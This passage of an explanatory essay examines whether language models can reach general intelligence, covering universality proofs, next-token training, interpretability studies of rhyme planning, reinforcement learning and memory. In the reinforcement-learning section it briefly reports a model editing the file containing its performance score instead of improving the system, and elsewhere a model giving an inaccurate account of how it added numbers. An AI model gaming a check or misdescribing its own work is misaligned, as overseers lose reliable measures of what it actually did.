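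These are the company's own figures. But if the weights do contain a correct interpreter, the Sudoku is a good counterexample to the common claim that autoregressive models can't solve such puzzles because they can't take back a wrong guess. When the solver finds a contradiction, it writes down a different guess.

The result tells us less about ChatGPT or Claude. The network has only seven layers, and its vectors have 36 numbers each. Percepta says that it built compilation machinery to generate the weights, and it describes its code repository as a way to compile programs directly into transformer weights, although its post also uses the word "learns" for how the model acquires the interpreter. So this model didn't pick up the ability to run programs by predicting text, and nothing in the post suggests that it can hold a conversation. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* had already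 shown in 2023 that a transformer with specially chosen weights could emulate a simple computer when run in a loop. Percepta's version is much closer to a practical machine. Both show what the architecture can do, rather than what it learns to do through training.

Tzamos also explains why he wants the computation inside the model. Humans can't fly, he writes, and building aeroplanes doesn't change that. In the same way, a model that calls a calculator still can't calculate. This is a fair point about the sufficiency claim. But people can cross oceans with aeroplanes, and the dead-end claim is about what a system built on the model could do.

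### Why universality doesn't settle the dispute

The proofs do rule out one argument about the sufficiency claim, that there are algorithms a language model could never run even in a loop with unlimited memory. If general intelligence consists of running the right algorithm, some input would make Gemini 1.5 Pro run it, though very slowly. But someone would have to write that algorithm first, so the intelligence would be in the input and Gemini would only be the processor. Its role would be close to an ALU's, and the proofs don't show that it could do the hard part, which is writing the algorithm.

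Very simple systems can also be universal. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that under their method of decoding, a 4-gram model can imitate any Turing machine. A 4-gram model is a table that gives the next symbol for each sequence of three symbols. It is only slightly more elaborate than the table of word pairs, which nobody expects to become an AGI. Rule 110 is also universal, and it is just a row of cells, each on or off, where each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. If universality were strong evidence of general intelligence, it would be strong evidence of general intelligence in these systems too.

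Hassabis's idea of generality, that a brain could learn anything computable, is much stronger. Gemini can follow the 2,027 rules because two teams of people worked out a small universal machine and a way to encode it as a queue, and wrote a prompt that made the model apply the rules correctly. A system that could learn anything would have to find its own procedures for new problems. The proofs don't test whether a language model can do that.

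Schuurmans and colleagues end with an "admittedly extreme" conjecture that a language model with random weights is almost certainly a universal computer before any training, and that next-token prediction only makes its behaviour understandable to people. They haven't been able to prove or refute it. If it is true, GPT-5 was already universal when its weights were random numbers and it could produce only gibberish. We could then learn nothing from universality about what a model gains from training, and would have to look for evidence of general intelligence in the procedures it can find and use when nobody has written them out.

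## Whether training on next-token prediction limits what a model can do

A language model learns its procedures in training rather than having them written in advance, and most of that training consists of predicting the next token of existing text. Critics often call the result "just a next-token predictor" and conclude that it can't do much else. The phrase can refer to a model's training objective, its output, or its internal mechanism. It is true of the objective in pretraining and of the output of every language model. But we can't infer from either fact how the network computes its probabilities, and that largely determines what the model can do.

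### What the objective rewards

The loss that developers minimise in pretraining is the cross-entropy. For a text made up of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability given by a network with weights $\theta$. If a text has three tokens and the network gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is (0.69 + 0.11 + 1.61)/3, or about 0.80. Nothing in the formula refers to how the network computed those numbers. A network that looks up stored phrases and one that works out the answer have the same loss if their probabilities are the same.

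Ilya Sutskever has used a detective story to explain how next-token prediction can reward reasoning. Suppose a new novel has five suspects, and its last page contains the words "the murderer was". A network that gets nothing from the clues can do no better than give each name a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.61. A network that works out the answer and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11. Similarly, a network can't copy the last line of a new proof from anywhere, so the most reliable way to predict it is to work out what follows from the earlier lines.

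But solving the case in a detective novel reduces the network's loss very little. If the loss averages 2.0000 over the last 1,000 tokens when the network guesses the culprit's name, solving the case lowers it to about 1.9985. The network can reduce its loss far more by learning grammar and common phrases, so it will probably learn those first and may never learn to use the clues. Training on next-token prediction therefore encourages reasoning only slightly and doesn't guarantee it.

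People also argue that a model trained to imitate human writing can't become more capable than the writers, but predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of a doctor's notes about a bat farmer with a cough. The doctor only had to record that the patient developed a fever, whereas a network predicting the fever would do best with a theory of the disease.

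A person can write "10403 = 101 × 103" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a network reading from left to right has to factor 10403 to predict what follows the equals sign. If the primes had hundreds of digits, no known method would factor their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, so we shouldn't expect training to find one, even if the loss rewards it.

The probability of any text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so writing one token at a time doesn't rule out any text in principle. It does make some texts much harder to produce than others. "101 × 103 = 10403" is easy to write from left to right, but "10403 = 101 × 103" is hard unless the model can first try out some factors in a chain of thought.

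### Two objections to the word "just"

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until children started playing with it and the manufacturer began to improve it as a toy, for example by adding colours. The philosophers say WD-40 is still just a water displacer, although many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and has hardly changed the formula since. They think language models are more like Play-Doh, because post-training optimises them to answer questions and give advice.

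If a thing's function depends on what its makers optimised it for, it is reasonable to object to calling ChatGPT "just" a next-token predictor, because its training continued past pretraining with other aims. The objection would not apply to a model that had only been through pretraining. It also tells us little about limits, since a model could be optimised to tell jokes and still tell terrible ones.

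Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that calling a model a next-token predictor doesn't explain what it can do. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens, so that fact can't explain why the first is good at baseball questions and bad at baking ones. They compare the view that a model "just" predicts tokens to the gene's-eye view in biology, which explains evolution by competition between genes and, they argue, misses how genes work together in a whole genome. In their comparison, the "just" view misses what the network has learned about how tokens fit together in sentences and paragraphs.

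Someone who says that models "just" predict the next token could reply that the training data explain the baseball example well enough. The dispute may also be partly verbal. The philosophers' main opponent, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models, but adds in the same passage that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model hasn't seen before.

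In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that calling an AI a "next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution optimised humans for reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. One level down, according to a neuroscience theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting itself. Alexander compares AI companies to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. The procedures that brains and AIs learn this way needn't be about prediction.

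Alexander's example is Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's length by, in effect, rotating the curve. The task is next-token prediction, but the mechanism looks nothing like a table of which tokens usually come before a line break.

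The comparison with the brain is loose. Predictive coding is an influential theory but not an established account of everything people learn, and people also act and face the consequences, which models don't do in pretraining. Alexander accepts that differences between the prediction tasks could be important. LeCun's argument needs no more than that, since he objects to predicting text in particular. The essay is a good answer to the claim that a next-token predictor can't reason by definition. How well a given model reasons is an empirical question, and finding that a model counts characters in a clever way provides little evidence about it.

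### Looking inside the network

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello. The network received only sequences of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they edited that activity to change the board, the predicted moves changed to suit the edited position. A network can contain information it never uses, but the effect of the edit suggests that this one used its representation of the board. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites this result and a 2023 follow-up that found the board encoded in a simple, linear way. But Othello has only 64 squares and a short list of rules, so a network can represent it completely, which isn't true of most of what people write about.

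#### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic says the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network that was easier to interpret. It was built from 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also injected "rabbit"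 or "green" features in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. After the line "There once was a bot named Claude", it originally wrote "Whose responses were never flawed". With "green" injected, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme.

This looks like planning, though the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

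The loss in next-token training is an average over all the tokens, and attention lets later positions read the vectors at earlier ones. Training therefore adjusts the computation at the line break to help predict both the first word of the next line and the rhyme several words later.

#### Mixed results in open models

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly, and the words leading up to it changed too. One model replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that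 this kind of planning is universal.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. A model plans only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to write that word and to prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should first write "an" rather than "a". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this consistently. In a similar task, some smaller models could do the arithmetic but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

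Even the largest model seldom planned far ahead when writing couplets. It usually started the second line without much preparation and used the first line to find the rhyme when it was near the end. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, but the words the model then wrote before the rhyme didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did.

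Ma and Rui tested whether models use the information that can be decoded from their activity. In the largest models of three families, they could decode the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B up to 63 percent of the time, but had almost no effect in the others, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin ran a similar test on small models. The replacement changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without it. Jacopin says this limits Anthropic's finding but does not refute it.

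These results count against sweeping claims on either side. Gemma settled on a rhyme at the line break despite being trained on next-token prediction, but a larger Llama model with the same training objective did not. Planning a rhyme a few words ahead is also very limited compared with the planning LeCun has in mind.

#### Silent intermediate steps

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives evidence of internal reasoning in newer Claude models. It describes a small set of internal patterns, the "J-space", each linked to a word the model could go on to write. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" was active before Claude answered 8, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6.

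The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns at every point in a text. Claude could still write fluently and find facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. These are a company's results about its own models, and the technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, says that the method captures the underlying structure only approximately. Still, the results are hard to explain if the model only matches familiar phrases. The J-space was already present in a model that had only been pretrained, so post-training didn't create it.

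### When the mechanism is a shortcut

Much of a model's work bypasses these intermediate steps. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in fluent Spanish.

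Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two kinds of mechanism to produce a single answer. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but it also used a shortcut. To add 36 and 59, it combined an estimate that the sum was near 92 with a last digit of 5 from a memorised table, and got 95. When asked how it had added the numbers, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

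Shortcuts work while the inputs resemble the training data, but they can fail badly elsewhere. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) cites a finding that language models are more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers are common in their training data. Someone who adds in columns finds rare numbers no harder than common ones. Ben Slama and Armetta conclude that the models only reproduce memorised sequences. That conclusion is too strong, because a mixture of memory and calculation would produce the same correlation. Their own experiment is also evidence against it. They trained a small Llama model on the separate steps of long multiplication and report that it generalised much better as a result.

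The same network can switch from one mechanism to another during training. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on addition in which totals start again from 0 at 113, like the hours on a clock. It soon memorised the training examples but failed on the rest. After much more training on the same examples, it developed a general method based on trigonometry, and its errors on new examples almost disappeared. So we can't tell from a low loss on the training data which mechanism a network has learned.

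#### A task that next-token training makes harder

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way networks are pretrained reduces the pressure to plan ahead, and cite 2024 work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. In pretraining, a network predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own output. If the text contains "an accountant", the network receives "an" before it has to predict "accountant", even if it would have written "a".

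Bachmann and Nagarajan studied a task that a network learns badly when trained on next-token prediction. The task is like finding a route out of a town with five roads, none of which branch. The network gets a map and a destination at the end of one road, and has to write the route. Choosing the right road is hard because the network has to trace it back from the destination, but every later step is easy because there is only one way forward. In training, the network sees the correct first step before it predicts the later ones, so it learns to follow a road and loses most of the training signal for choosing one. When it has to write a route itself, it picks a road more or less at random and is right about one time in five.

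This is the clearest case of next-token training limiting what a model can do, but the limit depends on the order of the text. The networks learned the task when they had to write the route backwards, starting from the destination. A model could also write the route backwards in a chain of thought, then give it in the usual order.

### From imitation to success

In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes asking a small model trained only to predict text who was president in 1880. The model continued with invented details in the style of a history textbook and never answered. Today's chatbots answer because post-training has changed how they respond to questions. Some of that training still teaches them to imitate examples of good responses, but reinforcement learning uses a different objective.

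Suppose a model writes an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, and a program gives it a reward $r$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then tries to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

which is the model's chance of getting the problem right. In a typical version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the developers adjust the weights to make the successful ones more likely. If two of eight attempts are right, those two become more likely even if no person has ever written anything like them.

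The model still outputs next-token probabilities, but they are no longer just estimates of what a person would write. Sutton's objection that a language model has no goal by which to judge its success is therefore much stronger against pretraining than against this kind of training. The model also has to continue from its own output, so if it chooses the wrong road, the whole route fails and earns no reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan, though they didn't test it.

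Success at a task means passing whatever check the developers have written, so a model can find new ways to pass without doing the task. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the file containing the score. Checks are also much easier to write for mathematics and code than for managing a client who has changed her mind.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

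A method that strengthens successful attempts needs some successes to start with. This has led researchers to argue about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. A common way to test this is to allow many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

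If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If reinforcement learning then raises the success rate per attempt to 80 percent, one could say that the model could already solve the problem and has only become better at finding the solution.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the original models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems.

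Further training can make a model more reliable but narrower. Suppose the original model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises one chance to 90 percent and reduces the other to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 percent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model has a more than 99 percent chance of solving each one, while the trained model can solve only one of them.

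Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual on a mixture of mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The trained model could solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The original had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, so it was not a purely pretrained network.

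In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to control what a model knew beforehand by teaching it invented operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of these operations. The model learned to apply combinations it hadn't practised, including longer ones. Next-token training on the same data didn't produce this ability. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new skills from existing ones, at least in an artificial task.

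Anthropic's 2026 work supports a more modest view of post-training as a whole. The J-space existed before post-training, but its contents changed. When a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication without realising the danger, "WARNING" appeared in the post-trained model's J-space while the model was still reading the message. In the pretrained model, it appeared only once the model began its reply. Post-training seems to have changed how the model uses a structure it already had, which could still greatly change its behaviour.

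Whether an ability counts as "new" or "existing" depends partly on how many attempts we allow. A model that gets a client's accounts right once in a hundred attempts is useless to a firm that can't tell which attempt was right, so raising its success rate to 80 percent gives the firm an ability it didn't have before. The distinction matters more when the initial success rate is close to zero. At one in a million, 1,000 attempts have only about a 0.1 percent chance of producing at least one success to reinforce, so developers would first need easier problems, better examples or partial credit.

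## Memory and learning after training

Reinforcement learning can add to a model's skills, but developers normally finish it before release, and the weights then stay fixed. LeCun, Hassabis and the AAAI panel disagree on much, but they all list lasting memory or continual learning among the things current systems lack. Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after release, without losing earlier abilities.

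An accounts clerk starting a new job knows what an invoice is, keeps the current figures in mind while she checks them, and looks up the client's address in a file. After six months she can also tell at a glance that an invoice looks wrong. A product built on a language model has general knowledge in its weights, the current invoice in its context window and the address in a database, but it has no obvious counterpart to the lasting skill the clerk developed on the job. That skill is also the hardest of these things to write down, because she may not know what she is noticing.

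### How much a window holds

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words a day, or 30 million in a working year of 250 days. At about four tokens for every three words, that is 40 million tokens. This reading would fill a context window of one million tokens, a common size for leading commercial models, in a little over six working days. It would fill the ten-million-token window that Meta advertised for one of its Llama 4 models in 2025 in about three months.

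Nobody remembers every word of a year's reading, so a system could manage with much less than 40 million tokens if it kept the right ones. The clerk also sees and hears things that a word count leaves out, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much a system has to select from.

The simplest remedy is a longer context window, but a text 40 times as long needs about 1,600 times as many comparisons between tokens. Models also use long contexts less well than short ones. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) cites evaluations in which the length that models could use effectively was well below the advertised limit. It also cites TRIP-Bench, whose tasks run to as many as 200,000 tokens, or about ten hours of the clerk's reading. Agents succeeded on at most half of the easy tasks and fewer than a tenth of the hardest ones, although length was probably not the only reason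 they failed.

Newer systems seem to stay coherent for much longer. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and claims that the model stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread of work. One billion tokens is 25 years of reading. No current context window holds close to that much text, so the software must drop or condense older text. The claim is an impression from use, not a measurement. A system can also stay coherent for a long time without getting better at the work.

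### Looking things up

Retrieval is a way to choose what goes into the context window without changing the window itself. Usually, a program cuts documents into passages, and a neural network turns each passage into a vector, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the program converts it into a vector too, finds the stored passages with the nearest vectors, and inserts them into the context.

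Looking up facts works well when the weights hold them unreliably, because searching reduces the need to guess. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30 percent of the very specific questions in a test that didn't allow web searches.

In *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Park (2026) argues that retrieval is no substitute for memory. One of Park's objections is that the system has to decide whether to store something when it first comes up, before anyone knows whether it will be useful. That isn't much of a problem for text, since 30 million words take up only about 180 megabytes and a system can keep them all. It is more serious for a device that records video all day.

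Park also objects that stored passages pile up and nothing reorganises them, so outdated ones are hard to find and correct. Park adds that a model has no information about what its database contains until the scaffold supplies it. Suppose the system saved a note in March that a client in Rotterdam rejects invoices without a purchase order number. In September someone asks for "the usual bill for the harbour project". The request doesn't resemble the note, so the search may miss it, and the model would have no sign that a note was missing. A clerk would probably remember something odd about this client. The scaffold's author could add a rule to search for the client's name before every bill, but would have to think of the problem first.

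### Notes that a model writes for itself

A model can also select what to record. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game that takes dozens of playthroughs to master. The models received the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and played the same part of the game up to 30 times. Epoch told them that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count and encouraged them to take notes.

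GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives that one experienced player achieved, though Epoch thinks they started out better than many beginners would. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because newer models started at a higher level.

The results show fairly clearly that the models did not learn to avoid "fatigue" as well as an expert does. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and gets 5.3 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and got about 7.7 rounds. The models also experimented very little. There are 32 broad types of deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but Opus 4.8 tried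 only about a quarter as many decks as some older models.

Epoch then gave the models a strategy guide with everything an experienced player could think of, and they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with more specific instructions helped more. So the models had trouble both writing useful notes and acting on good ones. Epoch warns that a better scaffold might have changed the result, although a few informal trials with Claude Code and similar software made no significant difference.

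The result is already partly out of date. In an update on 7 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch has now banned. A perfect score doesn't show whether Astra discovered the card's power by playing, which is the kind of learning the benchmark was meant to detect, or spotted the card in the list before its first game.

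Astra learns quickly within a session. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and the rules by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) says it did so on 96 percent of the levels. This is strong evidence against the view that a model with frozen weights can't learn anything new. It doesn't show that the learning lasts after the session's text is gone.

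ByteDance's Doubao (2026) describes a longer test, in which agents spend 12 hours trying solutions, observing the results and turning what they learn into better plans and files. In a test like this, an agent can make real progress while its weights stay the same. The plans and files can also outlast the session, provided a later session can use them.

### Changing the weights during use

The remaining remedy is to keep training the model as people use it. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. Suppose a tiny network has two weights and outputs

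$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.$$

Suppose a network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and both its weights are 1. We now train it on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. The second input is 0, so the second weight doesn't affect the error and training doesn't change it. The first weight rises to 3. The network now gets the new example right, but it outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2.

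Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, so the network was large enough to learn both. The new training didn't reach those weights because nothing in it preserved the old answer. In a large model, the same weights contribute to many skills, so training it on one firm's invoices could make it worse at French.

The usual remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, which would lead our tiny network to 3 and −1. Developers can do this when they train a new version, since they have the old data, but doing it every night for every customer would be much more expensive. Another method discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, but this also makes new tasks harder to learn.

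Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a memory module might take the form of a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. Training leaves a large table of weights $W$ unchanged and learns two thin tables $B$ and $A$, and the model then uses

$$W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and the thin tables are 8 numbers wide, training changes 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Each firm could have its own adapter, and removing it would restore the original model exactly. But while the adapter is in place, it affects every input, so it can still damage old skills.

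Other designs build the updates into the network. Park discusses MemoryLLM, which has one set of weights that stays fixed and another that changes during use, and Titans, which updates a memory as it reads. Titans makes larger changes when the input is surprising and lets older contents fade. Park objects that Titans still learns by reducing an error, unlike the hippocampus, the part of the brain that stores new experiences. This difference matters for a theory of how memory has to work, but a firm using the system would only care whether it remembered information such as the firm's billing codes.

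The models in Epoch's experiment had frozen weights, so their failure is little evidence of how well this remedy would work. In October 2025, Khoja, who also worked on *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering could probably close every other gap between current models and that definition, but that continual learning needed a breakthrough. They expected a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, rather than a new paradigm. If they are right, the result could still be a language model, and the lack of memory in today's models would not support the claim that language models are a dead end.

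Learning after release would also make safety testing harder. Epoch points out that, once in use, a system could acquire dangerous abilities that its developers had no chance to find beforehand.

### A score of zero for storage

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, quantifies this gap by scoring two models on the ten abilities in its definition, each worth up to 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
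|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage is the only ability on which both models scored zero. Both also lost points on retrieval, which means recalling what they learned in training, because they made things up. The storage tests include laying out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, summarising the end of a draft novel from the day before, and repeating a grocery list. A chatbot that saves its conversations to a database could probably repeat the grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues would call that a contortion, but a more lenient examiner might give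 the product some credit.

The equal weights are controversial. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that scored 90 percent on speed would get 9 points for it even if it could retain nothing between sessions, and asks whether we should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines the scores with a power mean. With an exponent of 0.5, GPT-5's total falls from 57 to about 49, and perfect storage would add 15 points instead of 10.

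In August 2026 the site of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed official scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September, AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated it on some of them. The zero for storage therefore describes models from 2023 and 2025, and Astra might do better. Khoja gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would need more than half the marks for storage, even with full marks elsewhere.

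### Is explicit memory the cornerstone?

Park thinks the problem lies in how language models learn as well as in storage. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which covers facts and events, from implicit memory, which covers skills and habits. People can form an explicit memory from one experience, while implicit memory usually builds through repetition. Park argues that language models learn implicitly, because training changes the weights gradually, spreads each change over many of them, and works by reducing errors. In Park's view, planning, logical reasoning and awareness of what one knows depend heavily on explicit memory, so AGI will need an artificial version of it.

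Park lists eight requirements for this memory. It should represent each experience with a few active units (sparse indexing), link the units that were active together (associative construction), give similar experiences distinct codes (pattern separation) and recover a whole experience from part of it (pattern completion). It should also change over time, store things after a single exposure, let unused links weaken, and do all this without relying mainly on prediction errors.

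Suppose the clerk's correction activates three units, for the client, the invoice and billing code 417. The memory strengthens the links between them. The next time the client and the invoice come up, their units activate the unit for 417 through those links. The memory has recovered the code after one exposure, without searching a database for similar text.

The neuroscience supports a narrower conclusion than Park's. Park cites the patient known as H.M., whose hippocampus was mostly removed on both sides in a 1953 operation. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, and patients like him also have trouble imagining the future. But H.M.'s measured IQ after the operation was above average, and Park also cites patients whose language and general knowledge survived damage to the hippocampus. So people can reason well about a problem in front of them even if they can't store new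 experiences, although they may struggle to run their own lives.

Park's claim is also hard to test. When a model fails at one problem and solves a closely related one, Park takes the failure as evidence that the model lacks explicit memory. When a later model succeeds, Park says that its developers may have trained it on similar problems. That worry is fair, but it means ordinary successes can never count against the claim. Park proposes a better test, which is to train a model without multiplication problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply. Park also proposes having a model track a changing situation without writing the state down. That seems too strict as a test of general intelligence, because people also use paper for long calculations.

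#### Older lists of parts

Researchers have tried for decades to list the parts of a mind. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R are programs that model human thought with "if this, then that" rules and a memory for symbols. The Common Model of Cognition is an attempt to state what these architectures have in common. Upreti and colleagues compare this tradition with current agents, which they divide into planning, memory, tools and control flow.

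| Function | Common Model of Cognition | Agent built on a language model | Park's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding current information | Working memory | Context window | Already present |
| Storing facts and events | Declarative memory | Weights, files and databases | Missing in the form AGI needs |
| Storing skills | Procedural memory | Weights | Already present |
| Sensing and acting | Perception and motor modules | Image and sound input, tools | Not among the eight requirements |
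| Monitoring its own work | An open problem | Mostly missing | Depends on explicit memory |

Park's eight requirements mostly describe declarative memory, which is one part of the older Common Model. Neither list covers everything a general intelligence needs, since even the Common Model's developers regard monitoring as unfinished. Still, the Common Model supports critics in one respect, because it has separate memories for facts and skills, so a better database would fill only one of the gaps. Su (2026) similarly complains in *Simulating Human Cognition* that most of today's agents add to what they know without changing how they decide what to do.

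### A person with a notebook, or an amnesiac with one

A clerk who keeps a notebook also learns from writing it and gradually needs it less, so she couldn't pass on six months of experience by giving the notebook to a colleague. An amnesiac has to reread the notebook each time as if someone else had written it. A language model with frozen weights is in the amnesiac's position, because a new copy with the same notes is exactly as good as the copy that wrote them.

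The comparison with an amnesiac doesn't settle how much the model can do, since the model reads much faster. Everything it has learned on the job has to be in its notes, and only a limited amount fits into the context window at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a million tokens carry at most about two megabytes of information. The firm's billing codes and a driving manual would both fit easily, but hardly anyone could drive after only reading a manual.

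Epoch's July results seem to fit the comparison with the amnesiac better, if the amnesiac also takes poor notes. The strategy guides complicate that comparison a little, because they show that someone who already had the missing skill could write some of it down. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are consistent with either comparison, since H.M. could also solve problems that fit into a single sitting.

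A better test would give a model that keeps notes several months of work at a job unlike anything in its training. Every few weeks, examiners would test it on new cases that its notes didn't mention. They would give the same cases to a person who started the job on the same day, and to a copy of the model that learned from the same work by updating its weights. If the model with notes improved as much as the person, there would be little reason to insist that memory has to be inside the network. If it levelled off while the copy kept improving without losing any old abilities, the amnesiac would be the better comparison, and developers would know which remedy to work on. If both models levelled off while the person kept improving, the critics would have much better evidence that something other than storage was missing.

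## World models, planning and experience beyond text

LeCun argues that even if a language model remembered everything from six months at work, it would still be unable to predict the results of its actions. His version of the dead-end claim is the most developed, because he explains why nobody can add this ability to a language model and is building an alternative. He argues that acting intelligently means predicting the outcomes of possible actions and searching for the one with the best outcome. In his view, predicting tokens can't supply those predictions outside language, because text comes in discrete pieces while sensory data is continuous and noisy.

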